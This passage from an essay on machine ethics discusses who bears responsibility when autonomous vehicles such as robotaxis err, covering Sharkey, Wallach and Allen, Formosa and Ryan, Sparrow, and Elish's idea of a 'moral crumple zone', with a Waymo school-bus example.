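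Sharkey's proposal is harder to apply on a public road, because nobody can say in advance which journeys will need moral competence. Almost all robotaxi trips are uneventful, but on any of them a pedestrian could fall in front of the car or an ambulance could come up behind it. Keeping robots out of all such situations would mean keeping them off the road and losing the large reduction in injuries that Waymo reports. Under a more moderate version, regulators would exclude robots from particular places and times, as California did in 2022 when it let Cruise carry paying passengers without a driver only at night and only in parts of San Francisco. Designers can also have the machine hand over to a person, but somebody has to be free to answer, as Waymo's queue of requests during the San Francisco power cut showed.

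### Who gets the blame

Wallach and Allen recognised that the term "artificial moral agent" might do harm. If people call a machine a moral agent, they may excuse its designers, programmers and users when something goes wrong. In a passage from *Moral Machines* that Allen posted in the online discussion, they predicted that companies would stress how hard it is to determine liability and would encourage no-fault insurance. Companies might also seek independent legal status for their machines, like a corporation's, to limit their own liability.

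They replied with the comparison to hiring a contract killer, which is sound and stronger than they made it. A hired killer is guilty along with the person who hired him, so there are two people to punish. But if a robot isn't responsible for anything, as Wallach and Allen allowed, people bear all the blame.

But an argument about what people ought to do doesn't remove the worry about what they will actually do. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. They distinguish this misdirected blame from a "responsibility gap", in which a machine decides something that no person fully controlled. They would fill such gaps by law, for example by making manufacturers or owners responsible for a driverless car, just as a dog's owner is responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every move.

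Sparrow takes the stricter view that designers or users who put a machine where ethical questions will arise that they cannot anticipate become responsible for whatever it does. When enough is at stake, this may be a reason not to use the machine. Sparrow's view would give companies a strong reason for caution, but it may be hard to apply when, as Wallach and Allen noted, many people each contribute a small part to a complex machine.

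Formosa and Ryan discuss compulsory insurance as one option. It would at least compensate victims without a long search for the guilty person, but a manufacturer whose customers pay the premiums has less reason to be careful. Some victims also want a particular person held to account, which an insurance payment doesn't do.

Companies can shift blame without calling anything a moral agent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The remote worker who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals is an obvious candidate. The worker gave the wrong answer, but other people had decided what the worker could see, how much time the worker had to reply, and that a single "No" would be enough to send the car past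 the bus.
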